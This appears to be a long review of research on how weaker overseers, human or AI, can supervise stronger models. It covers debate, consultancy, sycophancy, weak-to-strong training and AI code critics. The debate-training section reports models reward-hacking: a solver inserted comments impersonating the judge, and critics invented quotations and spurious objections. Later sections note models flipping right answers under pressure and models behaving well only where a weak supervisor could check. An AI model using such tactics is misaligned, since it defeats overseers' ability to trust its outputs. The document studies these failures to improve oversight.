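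People with a consultant corrected their errors about as often as people who read a debate. But among people who were right at first, nearly half of those with a consultant gave up their answer, compared with one in nine of those who read a debate. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more, without making them any more accurate.

The debate group's improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is less impressive because the group started below chance. The researchers wrote the false statements to be plausible and balanced the sample so that about half of the participants held the false general belief. Debate raised accuracy among people with that belief from 20 to 44 percent, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among those who held the true belief rose from 62 to 70 percent.

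In another condition, people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, almost the same as after a debate on the question itself. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

People were right more often when they were confident after the debate. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. An overseer could accept the confident judgments and send the rest elsewhere, much as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checker's doubtful verdicts.

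Combining several people's judgments helped too. After the experiments, the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their existing answers, so the group members never met. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5 percent of groups and a vote weighted by confidence in 65.3 percent, compared with about 59 percent for individuals who read a debate in the same experiments. The two kinds of vote differed by only two groups, so there is little reason to prefer either. When other participants discussed a debate together, they became more confident but no more accurate.

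### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true. Copies of GPT-4o argued in front of the participants, citing sources, and the participants could ask questions.

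Over 448 sessions, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. In another 448 sessions with a consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream group, so the experiment provides less evidence about correcting mistaken people than its recruitment of sceptics would suggest. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points, whereas the consultant raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points and lowered the mainstream group's by seven. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

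Participants changed their answers in the same pattern as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Those who started wrong switched to the right answer in 45 percent of debates and 46 percent of consultancies. Those who started right switched to the wrong answer in 15 percent of debates and 31 percent of consultancies.

These rates are not directly comparable, because one side of a debate always disputes the participant's first judgment, while a consultant sometimes agrees with it. Rahman and colleagues also report that when the consultant disagreed, participants accepted 75 percent of its right corrections and 51 percent of its wrong ones, a discernment of 24 points. In debates, they accepted 45 percent of the right corrections and 15 percent of the wrong ones, a discernment of 30 points.

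The six-point gap between these figures could easily be due to chance. Debate more clearly made people less willing to change their minds at all, presumably because one adviser was defending their first answer. This reluctance helps when wrong corrections are common, but it would hurt if nearly all the corrections were right.

### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. The table shows six of these models and the human participants.

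| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's score also fell after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

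Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so a debate could teach them little but still presented them with a well-argued case for the wrong answer. People knew much less, so they could learn more from the debate.

The researchers also tried to make the models start out wrong by instructing them to hold a false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief it had been assigned, true or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors, going from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction.

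### Panels of judges

Several judges might catch what one misses, so Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven models discuss each debate. When all the judges on a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority tended to join the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In panels of three, judges gave up a right answer against a wrong majority 25.8 percent of the time, and a wrong answer against a right majority 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

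Minorities that were right gave way more often than those that were wrong, even though they reported more confidence on average. This counts against the assumption that truth has the advantage in argument, but only weakly, because the difference was not significant in the main test, which took confidence into account. The false beliefs also came from instructions, which the models may have followed more stubbornly than instructions to hold true beliefs.

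Requiring panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels with a well-informed majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. Having members vote independently avoided this problem.

In panels of seven that mixed different models, by contrast, minorities that were right yielded to the majority 11.1 percent of the time and minorities that were wrong 27.8 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. This fits the earlier point that copies of one model share errors and so supply little independent information. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the personas.

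### A fairer comparison

Beating an assigned consultant is a small achievement, because a judge who believes everything the consultant argues scores only 50 percent. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which more capable consultants even made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. Kenton and colleagues themselves call this kind of consultancy a weak baseline.

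Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of whether debate beats simply accepting the answers of a model that is usually right. Suppose a single adviser chose its own answers and people responded to its right and wrong claims as they did in the experiment. If the adviser were right 90 percent of the time, independently of people's own errors, people would be about 79 percent accurate. Accepting every answer would make them 90 percent accurate. Debate gave 70 percent accuracy, so either approach would do better than debate if the adviser were right in a little over 70 percent of cases.

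The estimate probably makes the single adviser look better than it is, because a model that chooses its own answers tends to be wrong on difficult questions, where its errors are harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when the adviser argued for wrong answers it would have chosen itself than when it argued for wrong answers the researchers had assigned.

Carro and colleagues did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 was right on their questions, but the five larger models in the table were right 85 to 93 percent of the time before reading any debate. A participant who copied the answers of any one of those five would have scored far above the 57.6 percent that people reached after debate.

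Experiments with assigned answers are more relevant to an adviser that chooses where to mislead, because its good record elsewhere doesn't protect the overseer. The overseer then needs a method that works even when the adviser argues for something false, and debate reduced bad flips in both experiments with people.

### Letting the adviser choose

In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. *Open consultancy* uses a simple model to show how this could outperform debate. The model assumes that arguments for right answers are slightly more convincing on average, but that judges' reactions vary widely and unpredictably from case to case. The result of a debate depends on how the judge reacts to both arguments, so it is close to a coin toss. An adviser trained to be convincing would learn that right answers are more convincing on average and would choose the right answer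 every time. If the overseer then takes the adviser's choice as final, the variation in judges' reactions doesn't affect the result.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version without the training. They selected the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was right for 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In the matching version of debate, an opponent argued against the adviser's choice, and judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

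On questions about a hidden article, judges were more accurate with the open consultant than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with the consultant. Debate could still be the better choice in training, where endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Tests on code and logic

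Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with a kind of debate in which neither debater has to argue for something it would not endorse. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried five pairings of advisers and judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. Their main measure is macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even when most solutions are right. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they also give the changes in plain accuracy, after a commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate.

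| Task | Advisers / judge | Change in macro-F1 | Change in accuracy | Judge checked the solution itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | 82% → 31% |
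| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | 67% → 53% |

Changes are in percentage points relative to open consultancy, and those in the last two rows could be due to chance. The last column covers only cases the judge decided correctly. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's macro-F1 gain fell to 7.3 points.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges often summarised its objection without checking it. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. With only five pairings, this pattern is only a plausible hypothesis, especially since the pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones.

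Where debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore show the judge a single critique instead of running a full debate.

But the judges in the three successful pairings also scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, so accepting those verdicts would have worked about as well. The experiment therefore shows the value of having a capable model check the work, but the weaker judge added little to that check. The commenter similarly complained that a critic who is free to agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system and does not test what happens when an adviser wants to deceive.

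Some of debate's benefit over consultancy may also come from avoiding harm done by the consultant. In a later test on mathematics, the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 was 0.682 with full consultancy and 0.746 with debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. For Qwen3.5-35B, debate scored 0.690, higher than both full consultancy (0.535) and the solution alone (0.641).

### Training with debate

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to debate but did not train them to win, whereas the theoretical guarantees for debate apply to trained debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but found no such relationship for consultants trained to persuade without an opponent.

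In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward equal to the share of the judge's eight votes that called it correct. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and earned the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

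In ordinary training, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in ordinary training and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. The model trained with debate then stayed near its peak, while the one from ordinary training declined. This matters more than the difference in peaks, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

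This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge, and the comparison is fair because neither model had to defend an assigned answer. But in early trials with no length limit, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think critics trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. A similar experiment in 2026 by Wells and colleagues also made solutions more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

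Even with the cap, critics stopped conceding that correct solutions were correct. Some versions instructed critics to confirm correct work, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped considerably with this weaker judge, although replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests with untrained debaters.

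Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward critics for the truth. Critics learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was all they had to do, but improved only slowly when they had to convince the judge of the true verdict. The researchers attributed the slow improvement to a judge that was either hard to persuade or too erratic to learn from.

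## Experiments in which the overseer is a weaker model

Developers often use a small or older model as the overseer because it is cheap. In one experiment described below, GPT-5.2 cost about 17 times as much as GPT-4o to run as a grader. A model also doesn't tire, and researchers can give it the same case again with one sentence changed, whereas a person would notice the repetition. Developers may understand an older model better because they have had longer to test it, although this is more a hope than a finding. The model judges in the debate experiments were given two sides, but when only one critic objects, a model may change its verdict because the objection is right or merely because somebody objected.

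### What a flip rate leaves out

Researchers often measure how easily a model is swayed by its flip rate, the share of answers it changes after an objection. This figure counts good and bad flips alike. Suppose two overseers each start out right on 70 of 100 cases and change 30 verdicts after objections, a flip rate of 30 percent. If the first corrects 27 wrong verdicts and reverses three right ones, it ends up right on 94 cases, while the second ends up right on only 46 if it corrects three and reverses 27.

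Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied what accounts for this number in 11 frontier models, using about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback from a user and a request to answer again. A matched control omitted only the pushback. The control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any objection, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did up to 26 percent of the time on long arithmetic problems.

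These models were stronger than most overseers would be, and the objections were scripted and included no arguments. The experiment therefore measures how models react to being contradicted, but doesn't test whether the quality of a critique changes their reaction.

Wording had a large effect on the flip rate. On 240 short moral dilemmas, some lines stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, while others challenged the answer without proposing another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the flip rate compared with the control.

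| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | Hedged challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings by susceptibility to opinions and by susceptibility to challenges were almost uncorrelated. A developer who chose an overseer by testing it with "are you sure?" could pick one that gives way as soon as an adviser states an opinion.

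When models had to answer yes or no, pushback tended to move them toward "no", whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. If overseers have the same bias, an overseer under pressure will reject too many solutions when asked "Is this solution correct?" and approve too many when asked "Does this solution contain an error?" Asking both questions would reveal the bias.

Models also changed their answers in response to an opposing opinion far more often when they were unsure. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times and treated it as close to the model's decision boundary if at least four answers differed from the majority. An opposing opinion raised the flip rate about 40 points more on these questions than on questions where all 21 answers agreed. This is partly reasonable, since changing an uncertain verdict risks less. But the model always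 gave the same answer on most questions, and these still produced about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by opinions. Sending only the uncertain cases to another overseer would miss the flips on these questions.

### Working the problem again

The moral dilemmas had no answer key, so nobody could tell which flips were good. To check flips against known answers, Huang and Zhang had six models follow a small program that updates two counters over many rounds, then report whether one counter had passed a threshold.

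When a fairly confident user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. After a hedged challenge, the gap was 65 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when given the opposing opinion, so its discernment was about −16 points.

Sonnet wrote out new calculations in 15 percent of its replies in the control and in 70 to 91 percent after most of the civil objections. Between 85 and 94 percent of those recalculations ended with the right answer. After an objection, Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. In one case, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program, but then it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new, wrong value.

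Sonnet's improvement came mostly from redoing the problem, since the objections didn't indicate where the error was. A neutral request to recheck might work as well, without pressuring it to abandon right answers. Both approaches work only if the overseer can solve the problem, and a weaker overseer often can't. Most of the models ran with their separate reasoning mode turned off, so a model that reasons before every reply might recalculate more often.

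Written reasoning can also make an overseer firmer without making it more accurate. The researchers replaced some of Sonnet's answers with full derivations, some correct and some with an error planted in one round. A correct derivation made Sonnet less likely to abandon a right answer, but a flawed one also made it less likely to abandon a wrong answer after a challenge. Sonnet still corrected the flawed derivations far more often than it abandoned the correct ones. In a second set of problems, the benefit of correct derivations was no longer clear. On the moral dilemmas, a written rationale made Sonnet only slightly less likely to abandon its answer, and much of that effect remained when the researchers replaced the rationale with assurances of careful thought that were about as long but contained no argument.

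### A rebuttal or a comparison

An adviser will usually give reasons. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether it matters how those reasons reach the overseer. They had several models answer multiple-choice questions and picked out pairs of conflicting answers. A model then saw the conflicting answer either as a user's reply to its own or side by side with its own, with an instruction to choose the more accurate one.

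The model's first answer was right in about half of the pairs. In the rest, the opposing answer was always right, so the experiment measures how often the model accepts correct opposing answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. The table averages both rates over eight models.

| How the other answer appeared | Right corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
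| Side by side with the first answer | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 points |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 points |
| The same rebuttal with half the reasoning removed | 51.9% | 34.3% | 18 points |
| Answer alone, with a request to assess it | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 points |
| "Are you sure?" followed by the answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22 points |
| Short remark about where the reasoning went wrong | 58.8% | 38.1% | 21 points |
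| "The answer should be" followed by the answer | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 points |

Three of these formats contained an answer but no reasons. When the user asked the model to assess the answer and take its earlier analysis into account, the model accepted 24 percent of corrections overall. It accepted 54 percent when the user asked "Are you sure?" and gave the answer, and 84.5 percent when the user asserted the answer. Discernment varied much less, from 15 to 22 points, so the wording mainly changed how readily the models accepted corrections.

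Models had the highest discernment when they compared answers side by side, but the improvement over a full rebuttal came entirely from two Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 80 percent of wrong corrections when they came from a user and 43 percent when it compared the answers, and its discernment rose from 11 to 26 points. The other six models had almost the same average discernment in both formats.

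Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a correction as a comparison in a new session. That is good advice when half the corrections are wrong, as in their experiment. But if the acceptance rates stayed the same, bluntly asserting the correction would give more accurate final answers once more than about 55 percent of corrections were right. The 90 percent adviser in the earlier worked example is right in 79 percent of disputes. At the same acceptance rates, the models in the experiment would settle about 58 percent of those disputes correctly if they compared the answers, 78 percent if the adviser bluntly asserted its correction, and 79 percent if they accepted every correction.

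The comparison makes models cautious partly because it hides which answer came from the stronger model. A developer could keep the comparison and also tell the overseer the adviser's track record, but the experiment did not test this. Caution is more valuable if the adviser might be strategic, because models accepted wrong corrections less than half as often with the comparison as with blunt assertion.

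The quality of the reasoning also had some effect. For a sample of 319 full rebuttals, another model scored both the rebuttal and the original argument. Rebuttals that changed a model's answer scored slightly higher on average than the original arguments, while those that failed scored lower.

### When the grader changes the result

Whether criticism seems to help can also depend on which model grades the final answers. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed other models' written reasoning without access to the right answers. It checked whether each step supported the conclusion, and the reviewed model then revised its answer. On questions about cause and effect, two models graded the same answers. The table shows the number of good flips minus the number of bad flips.

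| Model that received the criticism | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Criticism had a net benefit for four of the five models when GPT-4o was the grader, but for only one when GPT-5.2 was. GPT-4o also wrote the criticism, so it may have counted some revisions as improvements because they followed its own mistaken advice. GPT-5.2, the stricter grader, can also be wrong, but a developer who used one cheap model as both critic and grader to save money would not have seen the disagreement.

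Tone also affected the results. On the causal questions, the researchers worded the same criticism either politely or sternly. According to GPT-4o's grades, the stern wording raised the rate of good flips from 25 to 31 percent and the rate of bad flips from 19 to 29 percent, so discernment fell from about 6 points to 2.

Criticism worked better on school mathematics, where the model had also received a confident but wrong hint. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 96.2 percent of the problems without the hint, 90.2 percent with it and 96.6 percent after stern criticism. In one case it calculated 45 and then answered 50 to agree with the hint, a contradiction that the critic could spot without knowing the correct answer.

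Polite criticism caused almost three times as many bad flips as stern criticism on these problems, but tone may not be the reason. In some examples, the polite critic repeated the hint. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly worked out that a house would cost $9,500 more than a buyer's budget. The critic asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant the model had missed a setup fee, and the model invented a fee to match the hint.

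A critic that checks only for consistency will also miss reasoning that is consistent but wrong. In 51 of the causal cases, none of the five models recovered from its first error. The critic also often misdiagnosed the problem. For example, only a third of its claims that a model had overlooked selection bias were right.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

During training, a developer can let the stronger model overrule the overseer without an argument between them. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weak model's labels, and the hope is that it will pick up the task without copying the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI in three steps:

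1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The student is the large model from the second step, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy from the third. If the weak model scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

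Students almost always outperformed the models that labelled their training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student has more capacity, is more limited in how closely it can fit the labels, or stops training before it absorbs the labels' errors. On the task closest to real training, predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the performance gap between the weak model and a student trained on correct labels.

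### The confidence term

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the student then trains toward a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is a probability, while the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α on the student's answer starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns the task from the weak labels before its own answers count for more. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which stops the student from drifting toward the same answer to every question.

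Suppose a sentence is false, and the weak model gives it a 70 percent chance of being true while the student gives it 10 percent. Without the extra term, training pulls the student toward 70 percent. With the term and α at 0.75, the student's answer rounds to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5 percent, so the student still judges the sentence false. Even a weak label of 100 percent would raise the target only to 25 percent, so late in training the method comes close to accepting every correction from the student.

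This makes sense when the student is much more capable, because it will then usually be right when the two disagree. With the smallest weak model and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent across 22 language datasets. When the student was only slightly stronger, the term had little effect or made results slightly worse, which is expected if the two were about equally likely to be right when they disagreed.

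Other researchers have found smaller gains. The research group EleutherAI tried several changes to the method on open models, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), which used models from the older GPT-2 series, also found only a slight benefit.

### Errors the student shares or exploits

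The confidence term makes shared errors worse. If the student in the example also leans toward calling the false sentence accurate, its answer rounds to 1 and the target becomes 0.175 + 0.75, or 92.5 percent. With the weak label alone, the target would have been 70 percent. This happens even if the student leans only slightly, because its answer still rounds to 1.

Even without the term, the kind of error in the labels matters as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues compared labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students learned to ignore them and became much more accurate than the labels. When the student could easily predict the mistakes, it copied them and barely improved on the weak model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified student, which inherits only the errors it can represent. The most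 accurate overseer is therefore not always the best one to learn from.

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the problem look easier than it will be. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people believe, including their mistakes, whereas the student models in these experiments had no special practice at imitating smaller models.

A strong model could also exploit the weak one's blind spots. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved well on questions the weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others. The confidence term does not protect against this, because it treats a strong model's disagreement the same way whether the weak label is wrong or the strong model has a different aim.

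### A weak critic with a strong reviser

Jin and colleagues propose giving the weak model an easier task. It reads the strong model's answer and suggests a direction, such as checking a missing condition, and the strong model then revises. The weak model doesn't need to know the right answer or decide who is right. The overseer offers the correction and the stronger model decides whether to accept it, which reverses their usual roles.

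The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, with and without a critique from the weaker model.

| Task | Strong model / weak critic | Strong model alone | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Phi-4 14B / Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | Phi-4 14B / Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

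The improvement in mathematics was two more problems out of 60, so only the result for following instructions is large. Some of that gain probably came from having a second try, but the researchers did not measure this by testing revision without a critique. They did deliberately reuse critiques that had turned a right answer wrong. With these bad critiques, at least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 88 percent of the instruction tasks, compared with 78 percent with no critique or revision. The content of the critiques seems to have mattered more on the science questions, where at least one of 16 attempts was right on 83 percent of questions with bad critiques, 84 percent with none and 90 percent with ordinary ones.

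The researchers then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a useful critique, without seeing one. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. This filter requires an answer key, so the weak critic was not the only source of supervision. Average instruction-following accuracy rose from 61.6 to a peak of 68.7 percent. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent after six rounds of training but fell back to 39.3 percent by the tenth.

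## Corrections the overseer can check: code, answer keys and proofs

An overseer can sometimes confirm a correction with a check it would never have thought of itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user wanted a Python function that opens files inside the folder "/safedir" and refuses all others. GPT-4 wrote one that tested whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to review code, objected that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass.

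A reviewer can make a folder called "/safedir-private" and try to use the function to open a file in it. If the file opens, the correction is right, regardless of the critic's track record or motives.

With checks like this, the overseer accepts almost no wrong corrections. In the earlier worked example, the 90 percent adviser offers 27 right corrections and 7 wrong ones per 100 judgments. Suppose 60 percent of the right corrections come with a test the overseer can run, and none of the wrong ones do. If the overseer accepts the corrections it confirms this way and treats the rest as before, its final accuracy rises from 92.2 to 93.0 percent. If it accepts only the confirmed corrections, its accuracy falls to 86 percent, which is worse than always deferring.

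An overseer also has reason to be suspicious when an adviser could have supplied a test but didn't, because only 61 percent of the corrections without a test are right, compared with 79 percent of all corrections. With the 99 percent adviser, though, 94 percent of the corrections without a test are right.

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right on every input, so they help most when the adviser disputes an answer that the overseer has approved. The adviser may need a proof to defend an answer that the overseer has rejected. If it writes the proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, so the overseer doesn't have to follow the argument. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues note in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that people with no formal expertise in mathematics have prompted some of the AI agents that solved open problems.

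### When a good argument is enough

Psychologists call a problem highly demonstrable if people who failed to solve it are still likely to recognise the right solution when somebody else proposes it. On such problems, according to *The more the merrier?*, a group will probably reach the right answer if at least one member can find it. This pattern is known as "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis set four conditions for it in 1986:

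1. The group shares a system, such as arithmetic, for settling the question.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right solution.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The folder example meets all four conditions. The strawberry argument fails the second, because the rater sees only the bottom of the range. A weaker overseer is most likely to fail the third, and a strategic adviser may lack the motivation that the fourth requires.

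People with the right answer tend to be more confident, which could also explain why they win others over. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10.

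After each answer, students read a short printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure that person had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. None switched in the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, but the answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 percent) changed their minds after reading a good argument. The more confident half switched more often than the less confident half (42 percent compared with 36), but the difference could be due to chance. None of the 19 people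 who had understood the puzzle gave up the right answer.

The researchers then changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was still persuaded by the argument, so readers were responding to its logic and not just its wording.

In a third experiment, students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. In all 11 groups where somebody had solved it alone, the other members adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of those groups. The researchers had excluded one group that rejected the usual answer because widowed people might count as neither married nor unmarried. In the groups, 55 students ended up with the right answer, but only 34 students then solved two similar puzzles by themselves. At least 21 students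 had therefore accepted the right answer without learning to reproduce the reasoning.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people gave up right answers to the consultant far more often than people did in the puzzle experiments. The puzzles contain everything needed to check an argument, whereas the consultant's participants were reading about unfamiliar technologies. People who solve the bat-and-ball puzzle have also probably already considered and rejected 10 cents, so they learn nothing new from an argument for it. The wrong arguments in the puzzle experiments came from people who were honestly mistaken, so those experiments don't test whether people can resist an adviser that deliberately misleads them.

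People can accept a confident partner's wrong answer even on problems they could check. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but seven of 12 also did when it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues think that some people in multiple-choice experiments are right by luck and so can't explain why their answers are correct.

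An argument persuades people better than a bare answer does. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### CriticGPT and the paid reviewers

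OpenAI built CriticGPT on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. The experiment is still useful because the researchers knew where many of the bugs were. They had paid contractors to put them there:

1. A contractor took Python code that ChatGPT had written for a user and edited it to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
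4. The contractor rated several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one had found the bug.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on these ratings with RLHF. They compared it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this first to the contractors' shorter critiques, then to their unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

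Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time on the altered code, and 63 percent of the time on code with natural errors that a person had already noticed. CriticGPT had less of an advantage on the natural errors because they were easier for people to find.

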